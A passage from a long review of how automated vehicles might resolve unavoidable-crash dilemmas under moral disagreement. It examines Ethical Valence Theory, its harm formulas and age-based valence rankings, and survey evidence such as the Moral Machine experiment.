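# Automated vehicles and moral disagreement: decision frameworks that do not depend on one moral theory

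## Why a vehicle's designers cannot wait for moral agreement

An automated vehicle drives itself without human supervision in at least some conditions. Its software controls steering, braking and speed, and so can affect road users, meaning everyone in traffic, including the vehicle's own passengers. Some manoeuvres reduce the danger to one person by increasing it for another. Engineers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about which of these manoeuvres the software should make, and people who agree about the engineering often disagree about the morals.

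Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, work through a simple case. An automated vehicle carrying two adults and a passenger under 18 cannot stop in time on a city street. If it swerves left, it hits an oncoming car carrying a minor and a person over 65. If it goes straight, it hits a pedestrian, also a minor. If it swerves right, it hits a wall. This is a dilemma situation, in which the vehicle's software predicts harm to someone whatever the vehicle does.

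Engineers program vehicles for emergencies without ever knowing exactly what each action will bring about, whereas many debates in ethics centre on idealized cases in which the person choosing does know, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In an example from Goodall (2016), *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, a vehicle's sensors give a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement and a 70% chance that she will run into the road. Some crashes also happen that no software could prevent. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a vehicle waiting at a traffic signal, with queued cars on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. A human driver would react on the spot, but programmers settle an automated vehicle's reaction months or years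 earlier. Even if they write no special rule for such moments, the code they do write determines what the vehicle will do.

Ordinary driving spreads risk too. In his 2016 article, Goodall discusses a patent for a vehicle driving in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The vehicle would move away from the truck and towards the small car to reduce the total danger. This usually has no consequences, but over millions of miles Goodall would expect truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody has consented to this transfer of risk. The gap a vehicle leaves beside a pedestrian raises the same issue.

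Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured such a shift across 683 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared a vehicle that minimised only its own risk with one that balanced its risk against everyone else's. The balancing vehicle took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk and cut the risk to other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. Other road users did not react to the vehicle in the simulation, so the exact figures may not carry over to real streets. Still, each setting reflects a choice about who bears the risk, and somebody has to make that choice before the vehicle goes on the road.

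Companies are already deciding at scale how driverless vehicles behave. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and now operates in 15 US cities, as Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to the state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

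### Four moral theories on one street

Moral theory is the obvious place to look for a rule, because its aim is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong.

Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's well-being. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a procedure for the vehicle's software. The software calculates each road user's expected harm (the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up), sums the results over everyone in danger, and selects the action with the smallest total. On the street above, the head-on collision looks worst, since it endangers five people at the highest closing speed. The choice between the wall and the pedestrian depends on how the expected harm to the three people in the car compares with the expected harm to the one person on foot. The rule doesn't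 limit the harm to any one person, and Evans and colleagues concede that it can come close to targeting one road user to save all the rest.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, starts from principles that bind people regardless of the total harm or benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) says that Immanuel Kant can be read as deriving all such principles from a single one, while W. D. Ross held that there are several basic duties with nothing in common. A follower of Ross might see a duty to the passengers, who have entrusted themselves to the vehicle, and a duty not to run down a pedestrian, and would have to judge which matters more in this case. Engineers tend to prefer a fixed ranking. Goodall describes one proposal in which the vehicle gives priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects, so on this street it would hit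 the wall. He objects that such a vehicle ignores probability and might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another car when braking would have led to only a gentle bump.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls accepted inequalities only if they could work out to everyone's advantage, so gains for the better off cannot justify a loss for the worst off. Rawls was writing about social institutions, but Evans and colleagues apply the idea to collisions by choosing the action that makes the largest expected harm to any person as small as possible. This test gives little guidance when the options have similar worst harms. At the higher of the two speeds in the 2020 simulations, the expected harm to the vehicle's occupants at the wall is almost the same as the expected harm to the pedestrian on the road.

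T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on behalf of themselves or another single individual, so the three passengers' objections do not add up to one larger objection. The pedestrian's complaint is therefore weighed against a single passenger's complaint. The passenger might add that the car is hers and acts in her place, a feeling that Evans and colleagues take seriously. Two contractualists could easily disagree about whether this gives her a reasonable ground for rejecting a rule that makes the car steer her into a wall.

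### Disagreement, pluralism and uncertainty

Philosophers have not settled which of these theories is right. Tersman (2021) notes in *Moral Disagreement* that some theorists give special weight to disputes like the one between utilitarians and Kantians, because people on both sides have had training, time to reflect and access to each other's arguments. People outside philosophy hold moral positions about how a vehicle should treat them that they did not derive from any theory. Moral disagreement means that these positions differ.

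Better information would remove some moral disagreement. Two people who disagree about the wall may actually disagree about how likely the passengers are to survive. Tersman calls disagreement "radical" only if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry, and philosophers dispute how much moral disagreement is radical. Derek Parfit hoped that moral views would eventually converge, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time. He may have been right, but a company with cars on the road this year cannot wait for that convergence.

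Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic moral considerations, none of which reduces to another or to a single master value. It is distinct from moral disagreement between people, since a whole society could accept pluralism, and two people who each believe in only one basic value could disagree bitterly about which one it is. Pluralism also differs from relativism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, because pluralists need not think that every value system is equally true. Pluralism is appealing partly because it explains regret after a correct choice. An engineer who was right to send the car into the wall could still regret what happened to the passengers, because their safety was a different good and not just a smaller amount of the same one. But pluralists must explain how to compare such different goods, and software cannot run without a method for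 comparing them.

Uncertainty about which moral theory is true differs from disagreement because one person alone can have it. Someone might know exactly how each of the three crashes would end and still be unsure whether totals or duties should decide. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* examines the view that people should treat this kind of doubt more or less as they treat doubt about ordinary facts. One worry it addresses is whether anyone can compare values across rival theories. The difference matters in practice because a public vote would give a manufacturer a decision when people disagree, but it would not tell an undecided voter what to think.

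### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance means that people tolerate a technology, use it or approve of it, while acceptability is a judgement, based on reasons and not only on opinion, that the technology deserves this. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016), Taebi warned that policymakers who assess risky technology tend to look at acceptance and can overlook important ethical aspects of the risk, especially when the risk crosses borders or affects later generations. He argued that good governance has to examine both acceptance and acceptability.

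Acceptance and acceptability can differ in either direction. A town might accept vehicles that shift risk from car passengers to cyclists, merely because most of its residents drive. It might also refuse a vehicle that would halve its road deaths. The literature can be hard to follow because Evans and colleagues mostly use "acceptability" to mean a fit with what the public expects, which is closer to acceptance.

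### Between pure theory and public opinion

Evans and colleagues expect the public to resist a vehicle that strictly follows one moral theory. Few parents will ride in a car that might sacrifice their children, however good the theory behind it. Evans and colleagues call such vehicles "morally superior robot villains", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Derek Leben. They cite an estimate of 1.35 million road deaths a year worldwide and report that the most optimistic forecasts have automated vehicles cutting traffic accidents by 90%, but those gains depend on people using the vehicles.

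If a manufacturer programs a vehicle to follow a survey of the public, the vehicle will copy whatever the answers contain, including prejudice, ignorance and selfishness. The answers also conflict. In the surveys that Goodall cites, people disagree strongly over how much risk a passenger should accept to protect pedestrians.

These worries differ in kind. If people would refuse to ride in a strictly utilitarian car, its maker has a practical reason to compromise, but their refusal does not show that utilitarianism is mistaken. The worry about prejudice is a moral objection, and raising it requires a moral standard that does not come from the survey. Evans and colleagues want a policy acceptable enough to win people's trust and moral enough to leave out the worst human inclinations.

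The proposed Ethical Valence Theory gives every road user a claim and a valence. The claim, which draws on moral theory, is a moral demand that the vehicle not harm her, and it is stronger the worse her likely injury. The valence, which draws on studies of public opinion, is a rank or weight for how acceptable society finds it to protect that kind of person. A decision rule, called a moral profile, then settles conflicts between claims. One profile, for example, favours the road user with the highest valence as long as the passengers do not face a severe risk.

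The theory draws more on Scanlon than on the utilitarians. Evans and colleagues consider special obligations, such as one towards passengers, as well as good results, and in 2020 they ruled out adding different people's claims together. They differ from Scanlon on who does the reasoning. His moral agent tests principles against the reasons people have for rejecting them, whereas the vehicle only acts on a principle its designers have selected. Evans and colleagues admit that this principle may or may not pass Scanlon's test.

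The framework is designed to leave open which moral theory is correct, which profile a vehicle should run and which personal features should count towards a valence. It can hold many moral positions and includes a way to evaluate how acceptable society would find the resulting decisions. It was not neutral at first, because it banned adding up claims, which is a position against utilitarianism. By 2023 this ban had been relaxed, and the rules in the later chapter include one that sums everybody's expected harm, weighted by valence.

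### The designers answer for the vehicle

The "without ethics" in the title of the 2023 chapter describes the vehicle, not the people who build it. Evans and colleagues deny that a machine can be a moral agent. A computer runs algorithms on symbols, and programmers and users supply the meaning. A system trained on pictures labeled "cat" does not know what a real cat is, and it is even further from understanding dignity or justice. When an automated vehicle brakes for a child, the morality lies in how people interpret the event.

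A machine can discriminate against people even if it has no notion of age or gender. In an imaginary example, a coffee machine takes no coins but sometimes pours a coffee when a customer stands in front of it and looks at it. Eventually somebody notices that young men get coffee and old women never do. Evans and colleagues call this a spontaneously acting machine, meaning one that acts without waiting for a command but sets no purposes of its own, and they regard automated vehicles in the same way. Designers have to limit the effects of such a machine before they release it among people.

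Philosophers have long disputed whether running a program could ever amount to understanding, and Evans and colleagues spend little time on the view opposed to their own. Their conclusion about responsibility does not depend on which side is right, because people chose the vehicle's objectives, its training data and the streets it serves, and a court or regulator can ask them why.

The chapter separates two kinds of question for those people. Structural ethics concerns how they design and govern the whole system, such as whether a manufacturer discloses what its vehicle cannot do, and whether a service provider draws new conclusions about road users from their data without consent. Tactical ethics concerns how the machine's decisions resolve conflicts between people. For example, the coffee machine could have one dose of sugar left when one customer is very thirsty and another has dangerously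 low blood sugar. The operator could be fully transparent and protect everyone's privacy, yet still not know who should get the sugar. Deciding that takes a tactical rule, which for a vehicle might put the safety of child pedestrians ahead of the safety or comfort of passengers.

In Goodall's middle-lane example, the vehicle between the truck and the small car may harm nobody on a given trip, but its position still favours one neighbour over the other, and transparency alone does not determine which neighbour that should be. This counts against the initial position of Evans and colleagues, who at first assign regular driving wholly to structural ethics because they think a vehicle in normal traffic can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. Later in the same chapter, they build valence weights into the vehicle's calculations for normal driving as well as for collisions.

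## Claims, estimated harm and valences: what the calculation takes in

Ethical Valence Theory requires a claim and a valence for every person in danger. The claim is based on the person's likely injury, and the valence is based on public opinion. Evans and colleagues compare the claim to a person's voice in the vehicle's deliberation and the valence to how loudly the vehicle hears it. They want to keep the two separate, but this is difficult.

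### Claims as reasons that can lose

A claim is a pro tanto reason to protect someone, which means it still counts when stronger reasons outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend still has a reason to be on time, even if she rightly stops to help an injured cyclist. According to Evans and colleagues, an automated vehicle in normal traffic has good reason to favour its passenger's safety. Once it cannot avoid a collision, the claims of pedestrians and cyclists conflict with the passenger's, and the vehicle should act on the strongest claim.

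This model comes from philosophical work on distributing benefits and burdens. In his essay "Equality", Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing between a city, where a disabled child could get treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy sibling would flourish. Nagel thought the disabled child's need was more urgent, even if the sibling stood to gain more. Evans and colleagues cite "Moral Luck", but the relevant essay is "Equality", from the same book. In *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, Lange (2016) describes the Competing Claims View, which requires a distribution to be justifiable to each person it affects. The justification depends on the strength of that person's own claim, assessed separately from everyone else's.

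Philosophers disagree about whether separately assessed claims may be added up. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but would save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) explains both judgements with a principle that adds up only the relevant claims. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) gives a test of relevance: a claim counts if one could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve was writing about public spending on health, but the test also applies to crashes. Few people could sympathise with a passenger who would let a pedestrian die to avoid a bruise, but more could if the passenger would otherwise lose the use of her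 legs.

Voorhoeve's view implies that several passengers facing paralysis might together outweigh one pedestrian facing death. The 2020 version of Ethical Valence Theory cites him as a source but follows Scanlon in not adding claims together. This is hard to reconcile with its stated goal that the vehicle should satisfy as many claims as possible, because counting satisfied claims is a way of counting people.

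Evans and colleagues also adopt Scanlon's restriction that nobody may appeal to how good or bad an outcome is apart from what it means for particular people. The wall in their simulation has a harm score of zero, and it would still score zero if it were a medieval monument that the whole town loved.

### Why a passenger might ask for more than equal concern

A passenger who sees the car as acting in her place probably expects it to favour her and her family, especially when she could be badly hurt. Evans and colleagues (2023) add that she may feel entitled to this even if she has only rented the vehicle. They call a limited version of this partiality "morally admirable", in which her being the passenger is one consideration among several.

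The comparison with ordinary loyalty is imperfect. Most people accept that a mother may rescue her own child from a river before a stranger's. They would be much less forgiving if she pushed the stranger's child into the river to save her own. A car that protects its passenger by steering into a pedestrian looks more like the second case, because it creates the danger to the pedestrian.

Goodall thinks ethics would probably require valuing everyone equally, but a manufacturer has a commercial incentive to protect the people who buy its cars. He worries that a company could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, where investigators would find it only by studying crash trends over a long period. A passenger's expectation of special treatment is not a valid claim just because it may help sell cars.

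The harm formula has no term for partiality. Designers who want to include it have to put it into the passenger's valence or into the moral profile, and Evans and colleagues rule out neither option.

### From a change in speed to a harm score

The software needs a number for the strength of each claim. The formula appears in a conference paper by the same team. There, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, start from the impulse in a collision, which equals the change in a body's momentum. They assume that harm grows with this impulse and with the body's physical vulnerability. For any road user, this becomes:

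harm = vulnerability constant × change in velocity at impact

The change in velocity is the difference between how the road user was moving just before the impact and just after it. For two cars, the software finds the final velocity from the conservation of momentum, treating the cars as points that move off together:

final velocity = (mass₁ × velocity₁ + mass₂ × velocity₂) ÷ (mass₁ + mass₂)

In the model, a car that hits a wall has a final velocity of zero. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian takes on the car's velocity. Because the car is so much heavier, the model assumes that it does not slow down, so the estimated harm to its passengers is zero.

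The 2020 simulation involves an automated BMW X5 weighing 2,105 kg and an oncoming Citroën C-Zero weighing 1,065 kg. In the faster of its two versions, both cars start at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A head-on crash changes the Citroën's velocity by about 15 m/s and the BMW's by about 8 m/s, which gives harm scores of 16.80 for the Citroën and 8.77 for the BMW. The formula therefore accounts for the greater harm to people in a small car when the other car is heavier.

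To decide when a crash is severe, Evans and colleagues use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 to 6. MAIS3+ means that a person's worst injury scores at least 3, and the European Union uses this as a standard measure for road accidents. A crash typically counts as severe if it carries a 10% probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The thresholds depend on the type of collision:

| Collision | Threshold in m/s | Threshold in km/h |
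|---|---|---|
| Car hits pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Car, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Car, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Car, near side (driver's side) | 5.56 | 20 |
| Car, far side (passenger's side) | 6.39 | 23 |

The pedestrian threshold uses a different measure, an Injury Severity Score above 9. This score is the sum of the squares of the injury values for the three worst-hurt regions of the body. Evans and colleagues call this threshold stricter than MAIS3+. It is stricter for a single injury, because one level-3 injury scores exactly 9 and does not count. But three level-2 injuries in different regions score 12, which meets this threshold but not MAIS3+.

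The vulnerability constant is:

vulnerability constant = 1 ÷ (1 − probability of a MAIS3+ injury)

The constant is 1.11 when the probability of a serious injury is 10%, 2 when it is 50%, and 10 when it is 90%. It has no upper limit and doubles from 50 to 100 between 98% and 99%, so when a serious injury is almost certain, a small error in the probability greatly changes the score. Evans and colleagues admit that the formula is imperfect. They would have preferred to fit harm to crash records sorted by vehicle type and direction of impact, but open databases do not include impact velocities.

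### Expected harm, with one case worked through

In an example that Goodall adapts, a bus veers into an automated vehicle's lane on a two-lane bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which would cause a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. That would probably end in a severe crash, but there is a small chance that the bus will swing back and nobody will crash. Software that used only the most likely outcome of each option would leave out this chance.

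Goodall therefore uses a form of expected harm. He considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity the hardest part morally, because it puts death, injury and property damage on one scale. Evans and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by counting only harm to people. Their formula is otherwise the same sum:

expected harm of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × harm in that outcome)

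In the faster version of the simulated street, if the vehicle goes straight, it hits the pedestrian at 14.1 m/s, and her harm score is 1.11 × 14.1, or about 15.7. In the model, this manoeuvre has an 80% chance of going as planned, a 10% chance of ending with the vehicle hitting the oncoming car, and a 10% chance of ending with it hitting the wall. The pedestrian is unhurt in the last two cases, so her expected harm is 0.8 × 15.7, or about 12.6. If the vehicle aims for the wall, it still has a 10% chance of hitting her, so her expected harm is about 1.6.

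These probabilities are assumptions that Evans and colleagues fixed in advance. They also assume that the vehicle knows everyone's position perfectly.

In the published results, the vulnerability constant has very little effect on the harm scores. Dividing each score by the change in velocity gives 1.11 for every crash above the severity threshold and 1 for every crash below it, whether the person is on foot or in a car. Evans and colleagues seem to have used the 10% figure for all severe crashes instead of estimating the probability for each one. The pedestrian's score for an impact at 14.1 m/s is 15.71, almost the same as the 15.80 for the people in the BMW, who hit the wall at 14.2 m/s. But the pedestrian has no car around her, and the impact is at twice the speed that already counts as severe for someone on foot, so her real chance of serious injury must be well above 10%.

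The harm calculation for the head-on crash has two further problems. In the slower version of the simulation, the two cars approach each other at a combined 14.87 m/s, but the BMW's velocity changes by only 5.10 m/s. Evans and colleagues treat the crash as severe because the combined speed exceeds the 7.78 m/s threshold. The change in velocity is the better measure, since that is what the passengers' bodies undergo. The harm score for the BMW's passengers is also inconsistent with treating the crash as severe, because it uses the constant for a crash that is not severe.

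The published tables also give the same head-on crash a 90% probability when calculating expected harm for the people in the Citroën but 80% for the people in the BMW. Evans and colleagues say the outermost manoeuvres should have a 90% chance of success, so the 80% figure is probably too low.

### What the estimate leaves out

The thresholds for cars come from American data on front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 who wore seat belts and whose cars did not roll over. The data do not cover children under 16 or people over 65, such as one occupant of the simulated Citroën. The injury estimates are therefore least reliable for the people singled out for protection in the valence table.

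Age also affects how badly pedestrians are hurt, but the injury curve averages over the ages in the population that researchers studied. The height of a car's bonnet affects which part of a pedestrian's body it strikes and how the pedestrian lands on the road. Inside a car, injuries depend largely on how people are sitting and how well the car's structure holds up. Large SUVs protect their own occupants and do more damage to other vehicles, for reasons beyond their mass. Errors in the automated vehicle's sensors add to the uncertainty in estimated harm.

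The calculation gives each vehicle a single harm score for everyone inside, which fits poorly with a theory that gives each individual a claim. A child in the back and an adult in the front may have very different chances of surviving the same crash. The thresholds also differ between the two sides of a car. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that their decision rules ignore the number of passengers in a vehicle.

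A vehicle that avoids one collision may cause another. The model covers only the immediate result of each manoeuvre, so if the vehicle hits a wall and bounces back into traffic, the software has not counted the people in the next car. Evans and colleagues agree that the vehicle would ideally account for additional harm, but they doubt that it must predict much beyond the immediate future, especially if the extra calculation would slow its reaction. Their position is reasonable for remote consequences but less convincing for a second crash a moment later, which the people involved would regard as part of the same accident.

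Evans and colleagues' general reply to worries about the harm estimate is that harm is only one element in the decision, so the vehicle does not rely on it completely. This does not help much, because a valence cannot correct a wrong injury estimate. When two people have the same valence, the choice between them depends on harm, as Evans and colleagues point out. The severity thresholds also determine when a moral profile switches from protecting one person to protecting another.

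A stronger reply would be that rough estimates are good enough for many decisions, such as a choice between an action that would probably kill someone and one that would bruise her. But in the faster simulation, the figures of 12.64 for the BMW's passengers at the wall and 12.57 for the pedestrian in the road are far too close to guide a decision.

### Valences as ranks and as weights

The 2020 article gives an example of a valence ranking with six classes, built from age and type of road user. Class A has the highest valence:

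| Class | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian aged 0–18 |
| B | Pedestrian aged 65 or over |
| C | Vehicle passenger aged 0–18 |
| D | Vehicle passenger aged 65 or over |
| E | Pedestrian aged 18–65 |
| F | Vehicle passenger aged 18–65 |

Evans and colleagues based the order on surveys suggesting that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. They offer it as an illustration, and other societies could use different features or a different order.

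The details of the ranking still need to be justified. A 70-year-old pedestrian ranks above a child in a car, but a 40-year-old pedestrian ranks below a 70-year-old in a car. Being on foot therefore counts for more than being a child in the first comparison, but for less than being old in the second. The age bands also overlap at 18.

When comparing groups, the vehicle gives preference to the one with more people in the high classes. The BMW carries one passenger in class C and two in class F, and the Citroën carries one in C and one in D, so the Citroën ranks higher even though it has fewer people in it. The lone child on foot is in class A and outranks both cars. The number of people can therefore affect the valence ranking, even though the 2020 theory does not allow their claims to be added together. The rule does not make clear whether one person in class A should outrank a car with four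 people in class C.

A ranking gives an order but no distances. It puts the child pedestrian above the older pedestrian without specifying whether a small injury to the child matters more than a serious injury to the older person. In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues use numerical weights that can express such trade-offs. Under the weighted version of the utilitarian rule, the vehicle selects the action with the smallest total:

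total for an action = sum over road users of (valence weight × expected harm)

They publish no values for the weights, but the 2020 results show how much could depend on them. If everyone has a weight of 1, hitting the wall gives a total of 14.2 (12.64 for the BMW's passengers and 1.57 for the pedestrian) and going straight gives 16.7, so the vehicle hits the wall. If only the passengers' weight rises, the totals become equal at about 1.25. Above this, the vehicle runs over the child, although a designer could easily consider a 25% preference for passengers modest.

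The break-even weight is also sensitive to errors in other inputs. If the swerve into the wall has a 90% chance of success, as the rule for outermost manoeuvres requires, the passengers' expected harm rises to 14.2 and the break-even weight falls to about 1.08.

To find the weights, Evans and colleagues suggest collecting standard cases, deciding what the vehicle should do in each, and searching for weights that produce those results. They would fit these ethical weights before the rest of the vehicle's settings, so that later tuning for smooth or efficient driving does not cancel them out. The procedure can be useful even though designers need moral answers before the calculation can give any, which may make it look circular. If people agree about easy cases, the weights extend that agreement consistently to cases nobody has considered. If people disagree about the standard cases, the method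 produces a separate set of weights for each side.

### Age can count twice

Age affects both how badly a crash hurts someone and how much other people want to protect them. Evans and colleagues note that some cultures especially value the elderly for their wisdom and perspective, while others prize youth and might be more willing to sacrifice the old. A local survey would detect either attitude, and the valences would reflect it.

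In an analysis of fatal crashes in the United States quoted by Goodall, the researcher Leonard Evans found that if a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old driver collide in identical cars, the older driver is three times as likely to die. Her frailty therefore gives her a stronger claim, whatever anyone thinks about the value of old age.

In a society that favours the young, an older person's frailty strengthens her claim, but public preference lowers her valence. The six-class table instead ranks older people above other adults. Evans and colleagues say this order reflects a preference for sparing people who are more exposed to injury, so the valence already includes frailty.

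The 2020 simulation does not count frailty twice, because its harm estimate ignores age. But adding age to the estimate will create this problem if the valence weights also reflect frailty. Suppose a better injury model gives a 70-year-old three times the harm score of a 20-year-old in the same crash, and her valence weight is then doubled because the public wants to protect frail people. Her claim now counts six times as much as the 20-year-old's, though the difference in expected injury justifies a factor of three.

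The same can happen with pedestrians. The vulnerability constant should account for their lack of a car's protection, but the table also ranks them above passengers of similar age.

Evans and colleagues recommend considering what kind of fact a valence rests on when designing a survey and analysing the answers. A survey could tell people that a child and an older person would suffer the same injury, then ask whom the vehicle should protect. Any preference would then be about age itself. If the survey shows only a picture of a child and an old man in front of a car, nobody can tell whether the answers reflect respect for youth or a guess about who would survive.

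### The two motorcyclists

Goodall imagines an automated vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. A vehicle that minimises harm will hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Goodall objects that this targets people who paid for safety and spares those who did not. By the same logic, a vehicle that must hit one of two cars would hit the one with the better safety rating.

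Evans and colleagues also object that if riders learn that automated vehicles will hit a rider with a helmet rather than one without, some may stop wearing helmets, making the roads more dangerous overall. They do not think that reversing the choice solves the problem. The vehicle would then hit the more vulnerable rider and seem to punish him for not wearing a helmet, even where the law does not require one.

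As an invented example, suppose both riders would undergo a change in velocity of 10 m/s, and the probability of serious injury is 20% with a helmet and 50% without. The formula gives harm scores of 12.5 and 20, so the vehicle hits the rider with the helmet. If the designers give helmet wearers a valence weight above 1.6, it hits the other rider. No weight is fair to both riders, and even at exactly 1.6, where the scores are equal, the choice depends on some other detail.

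The incentive problem is probably small. Very few riders will ever be one of two possible targets for an automated vehicle, whereas a helmet protects its wearer in every ordinary crash, so a rider who thinks about his own safety would keep wearing it. The fairness objection holds however rare such crashes are, since any rider who is hit because he was careful has a complaint.

The software could ignore helmets altogether. Evans and colleagues consider this wise because taking helmets into account would have bad effects on traffic, though they recognise that a helmet clearly affects a rider's claim to safety. A vehicle that ignores helmets will sometimes cause a worse injury than necessary. They also suggest using surveys to treat the issue as one of public acceptability as well as safety. A survey could show which drawback people would rather accept, but one of the two riders would still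 have grounds to object.

### Which features could a valence use?

The more features the valences include, the more closely the vehicle's decisions can follow public opinion. Object-recognition software might identify a person's height, age or gender, or an adult pushing a pushchair. Passengers could enter information about themselves, and vehicles or personal devices could share data on health, income or occupation. Evans and colleagues list these possibilities without endorsing them and expect most choices of feature to remain controversial. Income and occupation are the hardest to defend, since they don't affect how badly a crash would hurt someone, and a vehicle that used them would protect people according to their social standing.

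By 2023, Evans and colleagues are more explicit that a valence should not measure how popular someone is. They want it to reflect considerations such as vulnerability, fairness and liability when physical harm alone would lead to an unacceptable decision. If a driver causes an emergency by running a red light, many people would want liability to count in favour of the pedestrian who was crossing lawfully, but software with half a second to react would struggle to judge fault. Liability could also count against a child who breaks the rules by running into the road.

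Type of road user is a safer basis for grouping people. A vehicle can usually tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, and grouping people this way avoids judgements about personal worth. It may also be compatible with official guidance such as Germany's, which rejects distinctions by age or gender. Evans and colleagues suggest grouping road users by vulnerability, as traffic psychologists often do. The six-class table would then shrink to two classes, pedestrians and vehicle passengers, with perhaps a third for cyclists.

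Even this simple version needs a reason that the harm score does not already cover. If pedestrians deserve priority only because they are easier to injure, a good injury estimate already accounts for this, and the valence counts their vulnerability twice. A separate reason could be that a pedestrian brings much less danger to the street than a two-tonne car does and gets no benefit from the car's trip. This fairness argument would justify some priority for pedestrians even in a crash where everyone faced the same injury.

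Another approach ranks people by what would happen to them and to others. In a thesis on unavoidable collisions, Millan Blanquel defines eight ethical concerns in terms of harm to self and harm to others, and orders them differently for each of five ethical theories. The order determines how important each person or object is in the accident. This makes the source of each priority easier to trace than a survey-based valence does, but someone still has to choose which of the five orders the vehicle will use.

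## Measuring what road users and the public expect

Applying Ethical Valence Theory requires evidence about whom people want a vehicle to protect. Buyers have not had moral settings to choose between, so researchers cannot infer this from purchases and instead ask people what a vehicle should do in imaginary traffic situations. The best-known early studies gave people two options and treated every death as certain. Some early results did not hold when later studies added a third option, replaced certain deaths with risks, or asked about several values at once.

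### Forced choices between certain deaths

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six surveys of US residents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

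In the third survey, participants imagined a second person in the car, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole, but did not want to own a car that would make it. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points between different kinds of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others to have, and 33 as a car to buy themselves.

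Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to ride in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else's car minimises deaths. Governments often solve such problems by law, but participants disliked that solution too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a vehicle was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one.

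Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the US population, and these respondents answered in 2015 about cars that almost none of them had seen. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion at the start of a new public issue may not last. Still, the gap between the answers creates a problem for anyone setting a valence for passengers. A designer who asks what is moral will give passengers no bonus when many lives are at stake, but one who asks what people would buy will give them a large one.

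*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) surveyed far more people. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whether a vehicle should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The scenarios varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether saving them required a swerve. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

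The website varied several factors at once, so the importance of age could not be determined from a single answer. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the others. The probability of survival was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. If every age scenario set a younger group against an older one, visitors saved the younger group about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

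In the largest survey of the subject, the preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. The survey therefore gives little support to ranking pedestrians above passengers of the same age, as the six-class table of Evans and colleagues does.

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their own age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference, but answers differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. People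 in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. A valence table that fits one region could therefore be badly wrong in another.

Visitors chose whether to play an online game about car crashes, and a huge sample does not correct for that self-selection. The website also assumed that the vehicle knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. These limits matter in practice because other researchers have since turned the answers into votes.

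### When people can choose equal treatment

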